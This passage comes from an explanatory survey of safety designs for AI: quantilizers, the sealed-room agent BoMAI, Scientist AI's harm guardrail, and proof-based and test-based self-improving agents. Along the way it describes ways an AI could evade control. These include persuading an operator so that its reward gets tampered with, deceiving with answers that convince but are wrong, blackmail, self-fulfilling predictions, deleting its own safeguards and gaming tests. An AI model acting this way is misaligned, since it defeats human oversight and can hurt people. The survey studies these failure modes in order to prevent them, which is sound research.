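The chance of harm reaches these limits only if every harmful plan is in the best fraction. Without knowing which plans are harmful, no method can get more expected utility than a quantilizer while guaranteeing the same limit on expected cost. To multiply expected cost by at most $1/q$ whichever plans are harmful, a method must give each plan a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the most utility under that cap because it gives the best plans the full amount.

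In this example, most of the benefit comes from modest selection, and going from $q = 0.01$ to $q = 0.0001$ gains almost nothing while making the limit on harm a hundred times looser. The bound also applies to good events. A quantilizer can consistently do what people do on their best days, but it can't make a very rare success likely. If one plan in a million from human researchers would cure a disease, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if its scoring is perfect.

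The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of choices. Suppose the robot is tidying ten objects, and each time it chooses from the best tenth ($q = 0.1$) of what a person might do next. The quickest option is always to put the object on the heater. If a person would do this one time in ten, independently for each object, all ten would end up there once in $10^{10}$ tidyings. The robot puts all ten there every time, so the bound has weakened by a factor of $10^{10}$. If it instead draws one plan for all ten objects from the best tenth of complete plans, the factor is only 10, but the robot does much less optimising. Harms that need only a single action accumulate more slowly. With $q = 0.01$ and a base rate of one in a million at every decision, the chance of harm over 1,000 decisions is at most 10%.

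All these numbers depend on the unproved premise that base actions rarely cause harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but an action that is safe for a person may not be safe for a robot. A cleaner who reaches across a sleeping baby will feel a touch and pull back, while a robot making the same movement may not. A neural network that imitates cleaners also makes mistakes they don't. If it proposes a harmful plan once in a thousand times, the upper limit on the chance of a harmful plan for $q = 0.01$ rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

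Checking a base rate of one in a million, as in the robot's cup handovers, takes about three million trials. Testing the quantilizer directly against its limit of one in 10,000 would take only 30,000. Using the theorem therefore saves work mainly when records of the base behaviour already exist, or when testing the quantilizer would be too dangerous.

Someone also has to choose $q$ or an equivalent threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilising agent whose reward signal may be wrong, and leaves open the question of when such an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

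### A learner in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) keeps an agent that maximises reward but changes what the agent can gain. The aim is a general AI that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards a particular one. Rewarding the agent for completing tasks would not reliably achieve this, because an agent able to take control of the world could also take control of its own rewards, and would then collect more than it could by doing the task.

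BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its text only to maximise reward in the current episode. Whatever the operator does after leaving comes too late to affect that reward, so BoMAI has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world.

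BoMAI has to learn how the world works, so it starts with prior probabilities for an enormous class of world models. At the start of each episode, it takes the most probable model and plans the text that should earn the most. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the text instead. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely this is. Cohen and colleagues prove three theorems:

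- **Limited exploration.** The expected sum of the squares of the probabilities of calling the mentor is finite, so these probabilities fall towards zero.
- **Human-level intelligence.** Let $V_i^B$ and $V_i^h$ be the expected rewards in episode $i$ under BoMAI and under the mentor. With probability 1,
$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\,(V_i^B - V_i^h) \ge 0$$
- **Eventual benignity.** The probability that BoMAI uses only benign world models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as a parameter $\beta$ approaches 0. In a benign model, an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that its actions cause.

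Benignity must be proved separately because experience alone can't ensure it. One world model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the data perfectly as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent planning with the second model could gain by persuading the operator to leave the room and then arrange for someone to tamper with the memory.

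The parameter $\beta$ gives a low prior weight to models in which the reward depends on later tampering. Each cell of memory that a model uses during an episode multiplies its prior weight by $\beta$, which is less than 1. A model whose reward depends on tampering must use memory during the episode to simulate the outside world before it can output the reward. A benign model can wait to simulate the outside world until the episode ends, when memory use no longer lowers its prior weight.

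The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The intelligence results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers. To make this plausible, Cohen and colleagues let it consider every computable world, which makes the algorithm what they call "wildly intractable". The benignity theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model.

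The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at neural networks that had scored above the median on ten standard learning tasks, and found that larger environments tended to need wider networks. The pattern is loose, since a task with a three-dimensional state needed 8 units and one with a two-dimensional state needed 20, while two tasks with 24 dimensions needed 400 and 1,600. They call this evidence preliminary and say that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had left a loophole, because a program can store information in its own internal states instead of on its memory tape. Cohen and colleagues closed it in the later version by counting those states as well.

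Lowering $\beta$ makes lasting benignity more likely but weakens the guarantee about how soon BoMAI can do without help. The proved limit on how often BoMAI calls the mentor is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model. If that model needs 1,000 cells of memory, halving $\beta$ divides its weight by $2^{1000}$ relative to a model that needs none. Neither theorem gives a date. BoMAI becomes benign "eventually", and for the time before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that it will learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards.

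### The walls of the room

The agent's computer runs a formally verified operating system, but a proof about software cannot show that information stays inside a room. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

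Their argument that this room is sealed depends on physical assumptions, for example that information can cross space only as vibrations in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves, and that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes. The hardest part to seal is the solid support that holds up the glass box, because vibrations can travel through it. They suggest cancelling the vibrations and masking any that remain with random noise, but don't solve the engineering problem.

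These premises belong in the environment description $E$ of Jackson's formula, and someone has to check them in the actual building. Much simpler forms of isolation already fail in practice. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes test systems that people had wrongly believed to be isolated.

Even a perfect seal only delays BoMAI's influence, because the operator eventually leaves after reading its output. The theorem covers what BoMAI has reason to aim for, not what happens after the operator leaves. BoMAI earns reward for an answer that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues say that this kind of deception is "not a dangerous failure mode", because people can notice the mistakes and adjust the setup. That is reasonable if "dangerous" means a threat to humanity's existence, but people could still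 be hurt if, for example, a bridge were built from a convincing but faulty design.

The BoMAI paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern, because BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world and would lose nothing by threatening it. The paper argues that the operator can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. It also sketches a variant in which two such agents in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

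### A predictor without goals

BoMAI still maximises something, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes removing goals altogether. Its Scientist AI would help researchers and act as a guardrail for other AI systems, but it would not be an agent in the sense of a system that selects its outputs to achieve goals. By Jilk's broader definition, anything that repeatedly takes in questions and outputs answers is an agent, and its answers can do harm even if it has no goals.

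In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build the system with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's main result so far is a mathematical safety case from July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes the design in three stages.

First, software rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. If a web page contains the claim "it is fine to leave hot oil unattended", the record becomes "this author wrote that it is fine to leave hot oil unattended". The claim itself becomes a hidden variable, which may be true or false.

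Next, a neural network learns to estimate the probability of any statement given any other. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a prior. The network has to account for why people write what they write, and the truth of a claim is often part of the best explanation. Another component, the Explainer, generates relevant hidden statements, such as "the oil will reach its ignition temperature within 20 minutes". The network assigns probabilities to these and uses them to answer the original question. A user can then ask how likely a fire is, rather than what someone on the internet would say about it.

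Finally, ordinary code decides whether to release each answer. It asks the network for the probability of a specified harm $H$ if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, and calculates

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,P(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least a threshold $\alpha$. The same test can check another agent's actions if there is a safe default to compare them with. Because the scale is logarithmic, the test can block an action that adds a little risk and permit one that adds much more. With $\alpha = 1$, it blocks an action that raises the chance of a kitchen fire from 0.1% to 1%, for which $\Delta$ is 2.3, but permits one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, for which $\Delta$ is 0.4.

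The key restriction is that training must never select or reward a network for what happens in the world after it gives its answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains the danger. When predictions don't affect outcomes, standard scoring rules make honesty the best strategy, but they also give higher expected scores when outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose a robot cooks dinner unless it receives a forecast that its owner will probably order a takeaway. If the forecast is 95%, the robot doesn't cook, and the owner orders a takeaway 95% of the time. If some other forecast would leave the chance at 50%, a predictor trained on real outcomes would do better by announcing 95%, because the expected squared error of an accurate forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but less than 0.05 at 95%.

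Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data, so no such feedback reaches the network. If several forecasts would each come true if made, the surrounding code chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

Bengio and colleagues call training of this kind consequence-invariant. Their formal version requires the training process to treat equally probable futures alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published prediction affects the direction. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, but it could still steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues describe the formal requirement as strong and hard to test from outside.

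### What the safety case proves

The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous network by accident. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible networks into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. Then, at every training step,

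$$P(\text{the network is dangerous}) \le C \cdot R$$

The proof is short because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. Whether the inequality offers any protection depends on $C$ and $R$, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference between equally probable futures | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous network is at most $C \cdot R$ | Proved, given a finite $C$ |
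| $C$ and $R$ are small | Informal argument |
| The network approaches the posterior with enough computing power | Assumed |
| The exact posterior, used with the guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |
| The data contain enough information to recognise the hazards | Outside the theorems |
| Agents built around the predictor are safe | Future work |

The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If one network in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. The researchers stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

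But mistakes in a neural network are rarely independent. One false generalisation, such as that agreeing with distressed people always helps them, could cause all 10,000 errors without any hidden goal. An untrained network is an even simpler case, because its outputs may hardly depend on the question. It then gives almost the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot replies, so $\Delta$ is close to zero and the guardrail approves everything. If the chatbot is harmful, such a network is dangerous by the paper's definition. $R$ is the worst case over all bands, including those with very high losses, so it could be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. An appendix analyses each band separately. This would avoid the problem if training reliably moves the network into bands where such failures are rare, but someone would have to show that it does.

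Small risks can also accumulate even if every prediction is exactly right. If the guardrail permits 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.1, and the increases add up, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say that a real deployment would need a risk budget, or some other proven link between the risk of single answers and the total risk.

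The other large gap is between the theorem and the world. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, which includes only what the data give reason to expect. If the data contain nothing about a new type of battery that catches fire when wet, an ideal Scientist AI may approve a plan to mop around it, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem's definition.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The safety case contains no experiments. It gives requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of its assumptions to future work. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

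### Turning the predictor into an agent

Wrapping a good predictor in a short program produces an agent:

```
for each candidate plan a:
    ask how likely a is to achieve the goal
    ask how much a would raise the log-odds of harm
    discard a if the rise is at least α
carry out the remaining plan most likely to achieve the goal
```

People have strong reasons to write this program. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI is that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one". According to Wiblin, Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. The published safety case does not establish this, because it covers goals that arise inside the predictor and explicitly leaves out misuse and the safety of agents built around the predictor.

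The loop creates a problem that the predictor alone doesn't have. Bengio and colleagues expect overconfident predictions to become rare among the questions the system normally receives, but the questions that come up in a search for the best plan differ from those. Suppose the loop considers a million plans, nearly all of which pass the harm test, and the predictor badly underestimates the harm of one plan in 100,000, so that about ten harmful plans get through. If they are shortcuts that achieve the goal unusually well, the loop will choose one of them.

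With quantilizing, the program would instead draw at random from the best 1% of the remaining plans, so its chance of choosing one of the ten would be at most about one in 1,000. The agent would give up the very best plans, and the calculation again depends on an assumption about the base distribution, namely how often the program that generates the plans produces a harmful one that the predictor misses.

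### Less intelligence or fewer uses

Jilk thought that limiting an agent probably begs the question, partly because a limited intelligence is less likely to be general. This applies most clearly to the quantilizer, whose guarantee depends on never making any outcome more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does. A quantilizer may recognise a brilliant plan, but it still picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of the options. If the task needs something that people almost never do, the limit removes the ability to do it.

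BoMAI's room mostly restricts how people can use its intelligence. Its world models can cover physics, medicine and cooking, and in the limit it earns at least as much reward as its mentor on whatever task the operator sets. But it can't cook a meal as a household robot could, so a person who wanted its help with dinner would have to enter the room, ask for a recipe and carry it out. BoMAI also has no reason to prefer advice that will be useful next month, unless the operator can judge its value before the episode ends.

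Scientist AI does not act on its predictions, but adding a loop that acts on them would restore that ability. The ban on training with real-world consequences may limit its capabilities more, because the network can't be rewarded for the results of its actions. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle retain everything an ordinary language model learns from the same text, but they have not tested this. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio goes further and argues that the new design might be more capable than today's models as well as more honest.

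## Self-improving agents that must prove each change

Quantilizers, BoMAI and Scientist AI all depend on limits their designers built in. An agent that can rewrite its own program might delete such limits, or lose them by accident while making itself faster. One response is to let the agent make any change that it first proves is an improvement. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which so far exists only as a theory.

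### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. In a household robot, the first part would cook and clean while the second looked for a better program to replace both.

The proof searcher starts from axioms stored in the program. They describe the hardware, the program's initial text, the costs and rewards of actions, what people know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, normally the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what it observes in its own memory, so it never produces an invalid proof.

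The searcher also writes candidate programs. A candidate may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms, but it runs only after the searcher has proved the target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the candidate at time } t) \;>\; u(\text{keep the present program at time } t)$$

The right-hand side includes everything the present program might do later, such as finding a better candidate. Suppose the robot has 1,000 days left and earns a reward of 1 per day. A candidate would earn 1.2 per day but has no proof searcher. After another 100 days, the present searcher would find a program that earns 1.5 per day.

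| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Switch to the candidate | 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 |
| Keep the present program | 100 × 1 + 900 × 1.5 = 1,450 |
| Switch to a version of the candidate that also keeps searching | 100 × 1.2 + 900 × 1.5 = 1,470 |

The target theorem is false for the first candidate and true for the version that keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls a switch "globally optimal" when it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. There may still be a much better program that the searcher would never find.

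Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they describe a kitchen floor that is never wet, the robot may prove that a faster way of walking is better and then slip when the floor is wet. A Gödel machine also needs a fuller description of the world than a gate does, because its target theorem compares the value of two whole futures, while a gate only has to show that an action stays within a limit. In response to worries about uncertainty, Schmidhuber says that the axioms can include probability theory and a set of possible environments. The machine can then reason under uncertainty, but someone still has to choose which environments to include.

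### Why the proofs are hard to find

Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests short programs that generate proofs. If there are $K$ possible instructions, a program of length $l$ gets about $K^{-l}$ of the running time, so finding its proof can take $K^l$ times as long as running the program alone. Schmidhuber describes this search as having an optimal order of complexity, because $K^l$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. But with 32 instructions and a program of length 20, $K^l$ is about $10^{30}$. At a billion billion steps per second, the search could take 40,000 years. The machine may replace this searcher with a faster one, but it has to find the first target theorem with the slow one.

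Today's theorem-proving models could search far more efficiently, but they would still need a target theorem that follows from axioms people can write down. Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs come from very simple situations. In one, the machine earns the most by pressing a lever repeatedly, so a short proof shows that it should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. In another, the fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30, so the agent should leave now and plan the detailed route later. A new planner for a household robot would change thousands of later actions, and nobody knows how to write axioms that imply the new planner is better.

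Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but argues that people would be no better off. This seems wrong, since programmers regularly improve software by testing it, without proving that it is better. His better argument is that an agent with a single life can't test a policy for its whole life and then try another. But his own earlier systems did use experience, keeping changes to themselves only if faster reward followed and undoing the others.

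According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known system built since then replaces the proofs with tests.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even with unlimited time, a proof searcher has trouble approving a successor that also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in their 2013 manuscript *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A design "tiles" if its agents approve successors of the same design.

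Let $T$ be a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The formula $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. $T$ can prove this formula only when it also proves $\varphi$ itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, adding "not $\varphi$" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it is inconsistent. "Not $\varphi$" therefore contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

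Now suppose that a robot, R1, takes an action only if $T$ proves that nobody will be injured as a result. It considers handing over to R2, which plans better and follows the same rule. Let $\varphi_b$ be the statement "if R2 does $b$, nobody is injured". R1 would like to reason as follows:

1. R2 will do some action $b$, though R1 cannot predict which.
2. R2 acts only on proofs, so $T$ proves $\varphi_b$.
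3. Therefore $\varphi_b$ is true.
4. Therefore nobody is injured.

Step 3 uses $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$. By Löb's theorem, R1 can take this step only for actions where $T$ already proves $\varphi_b$. R1 would have to prove in advance that every action R2 might choose is safe, so R2's better planning would be of little use.

A cleverer choice of $T$ doesn't help. Suppose $b$ is the action of throwing a pan of hot oil, and $T$ proves $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$. Then $T$ also proves $\varphi_b$, and once R2 finds that proof, its rule permits it to throw the oil.

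Such an agent would even reject an exact copy of itself. Let X be a program that installs any successor that $T$ proves safe, where a safe program never installs an unsafe one. If $T$ proved X safe, $T$ would also prove that every program it proves safe is safe. Given a program that $T$ proves unsafe, $T$ could then prove that it has no proof of the program's safety. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so $T$ would have proved its own consistency, which is impossible if $T$ is consistent. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a LessWrong post, discusses a program that accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself safe until its rule changes slightly.

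Jilk argued that no program can judge every possible successor. The Löbian obstacle arises even with a single successor whose code the agent knows completely. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove this obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

Schmidhuber discusses Gödel's and Rice's theorems but not Löb's, and the omission seems to matter. He suggests that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to prove useful. But finding switches to new code sooner is useful only if those switches are improvements, and the machine makes them because its axioms prove a target theorem. It cannot show in general that whatever its axioms prove is true. It might still approve the change for another reason, such as that a faster searcher leaves more time for other tasks.

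### Weaker theories for successors

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let $T_0$ be the basic theory, and build each further level by adding trust in the level below:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \{\text{if } T_n \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi\}\ \text{for every } \varphi$$

If R1 reasons in $T_5$ and R2 acts only on proofs in $T_4$, R1 can complete step 3, because $T_5$ includes that step as an axiom. R2 can then approve a successor that uses $T_3$, and so on down to $T_0$. An agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve a successor this way. Each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, $T_5$ proves that $T_4$ is consistent, which $T_4$ itself does not prove.

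An agent that starts at a higher level takes longer to run out of levels. A robot that starts at level 1,000,000 and replaces itself once a day could continue for more than 2,700 years. But an agent also relies on its own later decisions whenever it makes a plan without settling the details. If it treats itself one second from now as a successor, and does so every second, it will use up the same million levels in less than 12 days. Infinite levels don't solve this, because any descending sequence of them still ends after finitely many steps.

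The lost reasoning strength would probably matter little in a kitchen, because proofs about stopping distances don't depend on whether $T_4$ is consistent. The limit on the number of generations is therefore the more serious drawback. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* also describes finite chains of proof-based agents as fairly well understood.

### Repairs without a loss of strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which the sequence of agents never ends and no agent's reasoning falls below a set level. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) calls these constructions clever but doubts that any standard solution exists, and proposes another approach.

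His simplest case is a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports a proof of $\varphi$, the statement that an action is safe, the machine knows only that $T$ proves $\varphi$, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line. A rule could instead let the machine act on "$T$ proves $\varphi$" as well as on $\varphi$. But if it proves only "either $\varphi$ is true or $T$ proves $\varphi$", it still can't act, because it hasn't proved either one separately, even though either would permit the action.

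Weaver adds a new notion, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. Write $J\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is assertible". His system includes $\varphi \rightarrow J\varphi$ but not $J\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. It also does without the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Within these limits, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible:

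$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow J\varphi$$

Löb's theorem is no obstacle here because the conclusion is $J\varphi$, not $\varphi$. The machine may now act on $J\varphi$ wherever it could act on $\varphi$. Both possibilities lead to $J\varphi$, so the machine can act.

The logic must exclude the step from $J\varphi$ to $\varphi$ because it would allow a version of the liar paradox. Let $L$ be the sentence "$L$ is not assertible". If $L$ were true, it would be assertible by $\varphi \rightarrow J\varphi$, which contradicts $L$, so $L$ is false. With the excluded step, "not $L$" would imply that $L$ is not assertible, which is $L$ itself, a contradiction.

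Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder. Weaver lets agent number $i$ act if it proves that the action makes the goal $\Gamma$ assertible $\kappa_i$ times over, written $J^{\kappa_i}\Gamma$, where

$$\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + 1, \quad \kappa_2 = \kappa_3 + 1, \quad \ldots$$

The first agent knows that the second acts only with a proof of $J^{\kappa_2}\Gamma$. The step from provable to assertible adds one more $J$, which gives the $J^{\kappa_1}\Gamma$ that the first agent requires. Every agent uses the same theory, and the sequence never ends. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the $\kappa_i$ have no definite values. Any single proof uses only finitely many of them, and Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as some unspecified, very large number.

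The drawback is that the approval is weaker. The first robot proves a statement of the form "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... nobody is injured", and no rule lets it conclude from this that nobody will be injured. Weaver shows that if the basic theory is sound, his system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, at any finite depth of nesting. But "nobody is injured" isn't a statement of arithmetic, and he assumes without proof that a similar theorem holds for the version with successors.

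### Agents that reason with probabilities

One reason for abandoning the Löbian approach, given in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators*, is that results based on probabilities seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turned this into theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self.

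Their main theorem concerns an agent that responds to each observation $o$ with

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here $p$ represents the agent's beliefs before it observed anything, so it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that, under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites one of its other responses. Forcing itself to give a certain response is worth no more than giving that response by choice, and the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good. Unlike R1, this agent doesn't need to know which action it will take.

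One assumption is that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, it expects to earn more by pressing red now. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

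Another assumption is that the agent values a future choice as highly as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also restrict each modification to changing one response, without triggering further modifications. An agent that can already calculate every expected utility has nothing to gain from a faster algorithm, so the theorem applies much better to keeping a design stable than to improving it. It applies equally to bad goals, so a robot that maximises the dirt it collects would have no reason to stop.

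*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, prompted by *Understanding Trust*, tries to relax the chess-move assumption. It allows the agent's estimate to be too low by up to $\varepsilon$, and shows that a modification can then look better by at most $\varepsilon$. Under further assumptions, the average error tends to zero as the agent learns, but the agent can still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, a robot's average error tends to zero even if it misjudges a modification on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one bad modification might be enough to remove a safeguard. If the agent must also find the best policy overall, it has to explore, which is dangerous for a machine that can injure people.

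A realistic theorem would have to cover agents that can't finish all their calculations. In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he has many ideas for his next tiling theorem but has struggled to narrow them down to an achievable step.

### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that edit their own code. It keeps an archive of agents and works roughly like this:

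```
repeat:
    choose parent agents from the archive
    let each parent edit a copy of its own code
    test the new agents on programming tasks
    add the useful ones to the archive and discard the rest
```

The system doesn't need a theorem about future reward. It keeps an archive of agents, so it can return to an older one and try a different change instead of relying on a single line of descent. The agents can rewrite their own code but not the process that maintains the archive and selects parents.

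Schmidhuber's objection about using up a whole life doesn't apply here, because programming tasks are short and repeatable, and a failed version wastes only computing time. A household robot could use the same method in a simulator, but a flaw in how it carries soup might appear only in a real kitchen.

Several later systems change what the agents can edit or how the search chooses among agents. The table draws on the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) and on *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

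| System | Main difference from the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Judges an agent by the promise of its whole line of descendants |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Changes its own tools while it is working on a task |
| Hyperagents | Can also edit the procedure that produces modifications |

The first of these responds to a weakness in choosing parents by their test scores. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks may have descendants that never get past 52%, while one that solves 45% may lead to agents that solve 60%. A proof of the target theorem would account for this potential automatically, whereas researchers who rely on testing have to estimate it.

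Tests can also provide a statistical guarantee, but this is harder when the system selects the agents that pass. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. If the system produces 1,000 such agents, about 48 will pass, and they will all seem more reliable than they are. Using 330 tests, with fresh ones for each agent, reduces the chance that even one of the 1,000 passes to less than 5%. The guarantee is therefore compatible with a large search, since it needs only a modest increase in tests. The guarantee fails if the tests don't resemble later use, or if an agent finds a way to pass them without doing the work.

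### Proving less about each successor

The Gödel machine has to prove that a change makes it better. Safety usually requires a much narrower guarantee, such as a limit on how fast a cooking robot's arm can move near people. A proof can show that the new version obeys that limit, while tests determine whether it cooks better. If the tests are wrong, the robot wastes time or burns the dinner, but its arm still stays within the limit.

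A gate can enforce such a limit. If a fixed driver caps every motor command and no planner can bypass or change it, one proof covers every later planner. No planner has to trust another's reasoning, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle and the theory doesn't have to weaken with each generation. Weaver similarly proposes restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

Some rules are about the planner itself, for instance that it must finish each calculation within ten milliseconds or never leave a bank password in readable memory. For these, a fixed installer can demand a proof with each new planner:

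```
given a new planner y and a proof:
    if the proof is valid and shows that y obeys the fixed rule:
        install y
    otherwise:
        keep the present planner
```

The installer's guarantee depends on the soundness of the theory $T$ in which it checks proofs. By Löb's theorem, a planner that reasons in $T$ can't prove in general that $T$ is sound, but it doesn't need to, because no planner can replace the installer. The people who set up the installer have to accept $T$ once, and every planner it approves will then obey the rule, for any number of generations. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification doesn't prevent this either, since the installer may reject safe planners that come without a proof.

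The arrangement therefore avoids the general trust that caused the obstacle, but the robot cannot make some improvements without human help. If a better camera made it safe to move the arm quickly near people, the robot would still have to move slowly until someone approved a new driver. The installer would also reject a good planner if nobody could prove that it obeyed the rule. How much this limits the robot depends on the rule. It is fairly easy to prove that a neural network of fixed size meets a time limit, but a rule that the planner must never mistake a child for a chair would probably exclude every planner that uses a camera.

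Systems like Hyperagents, which can edit their own procedure for producing modifications, could still work within such limits. They could change that procedure freely, as long as it cannot alter the driver, the installer or the rule.

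## Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

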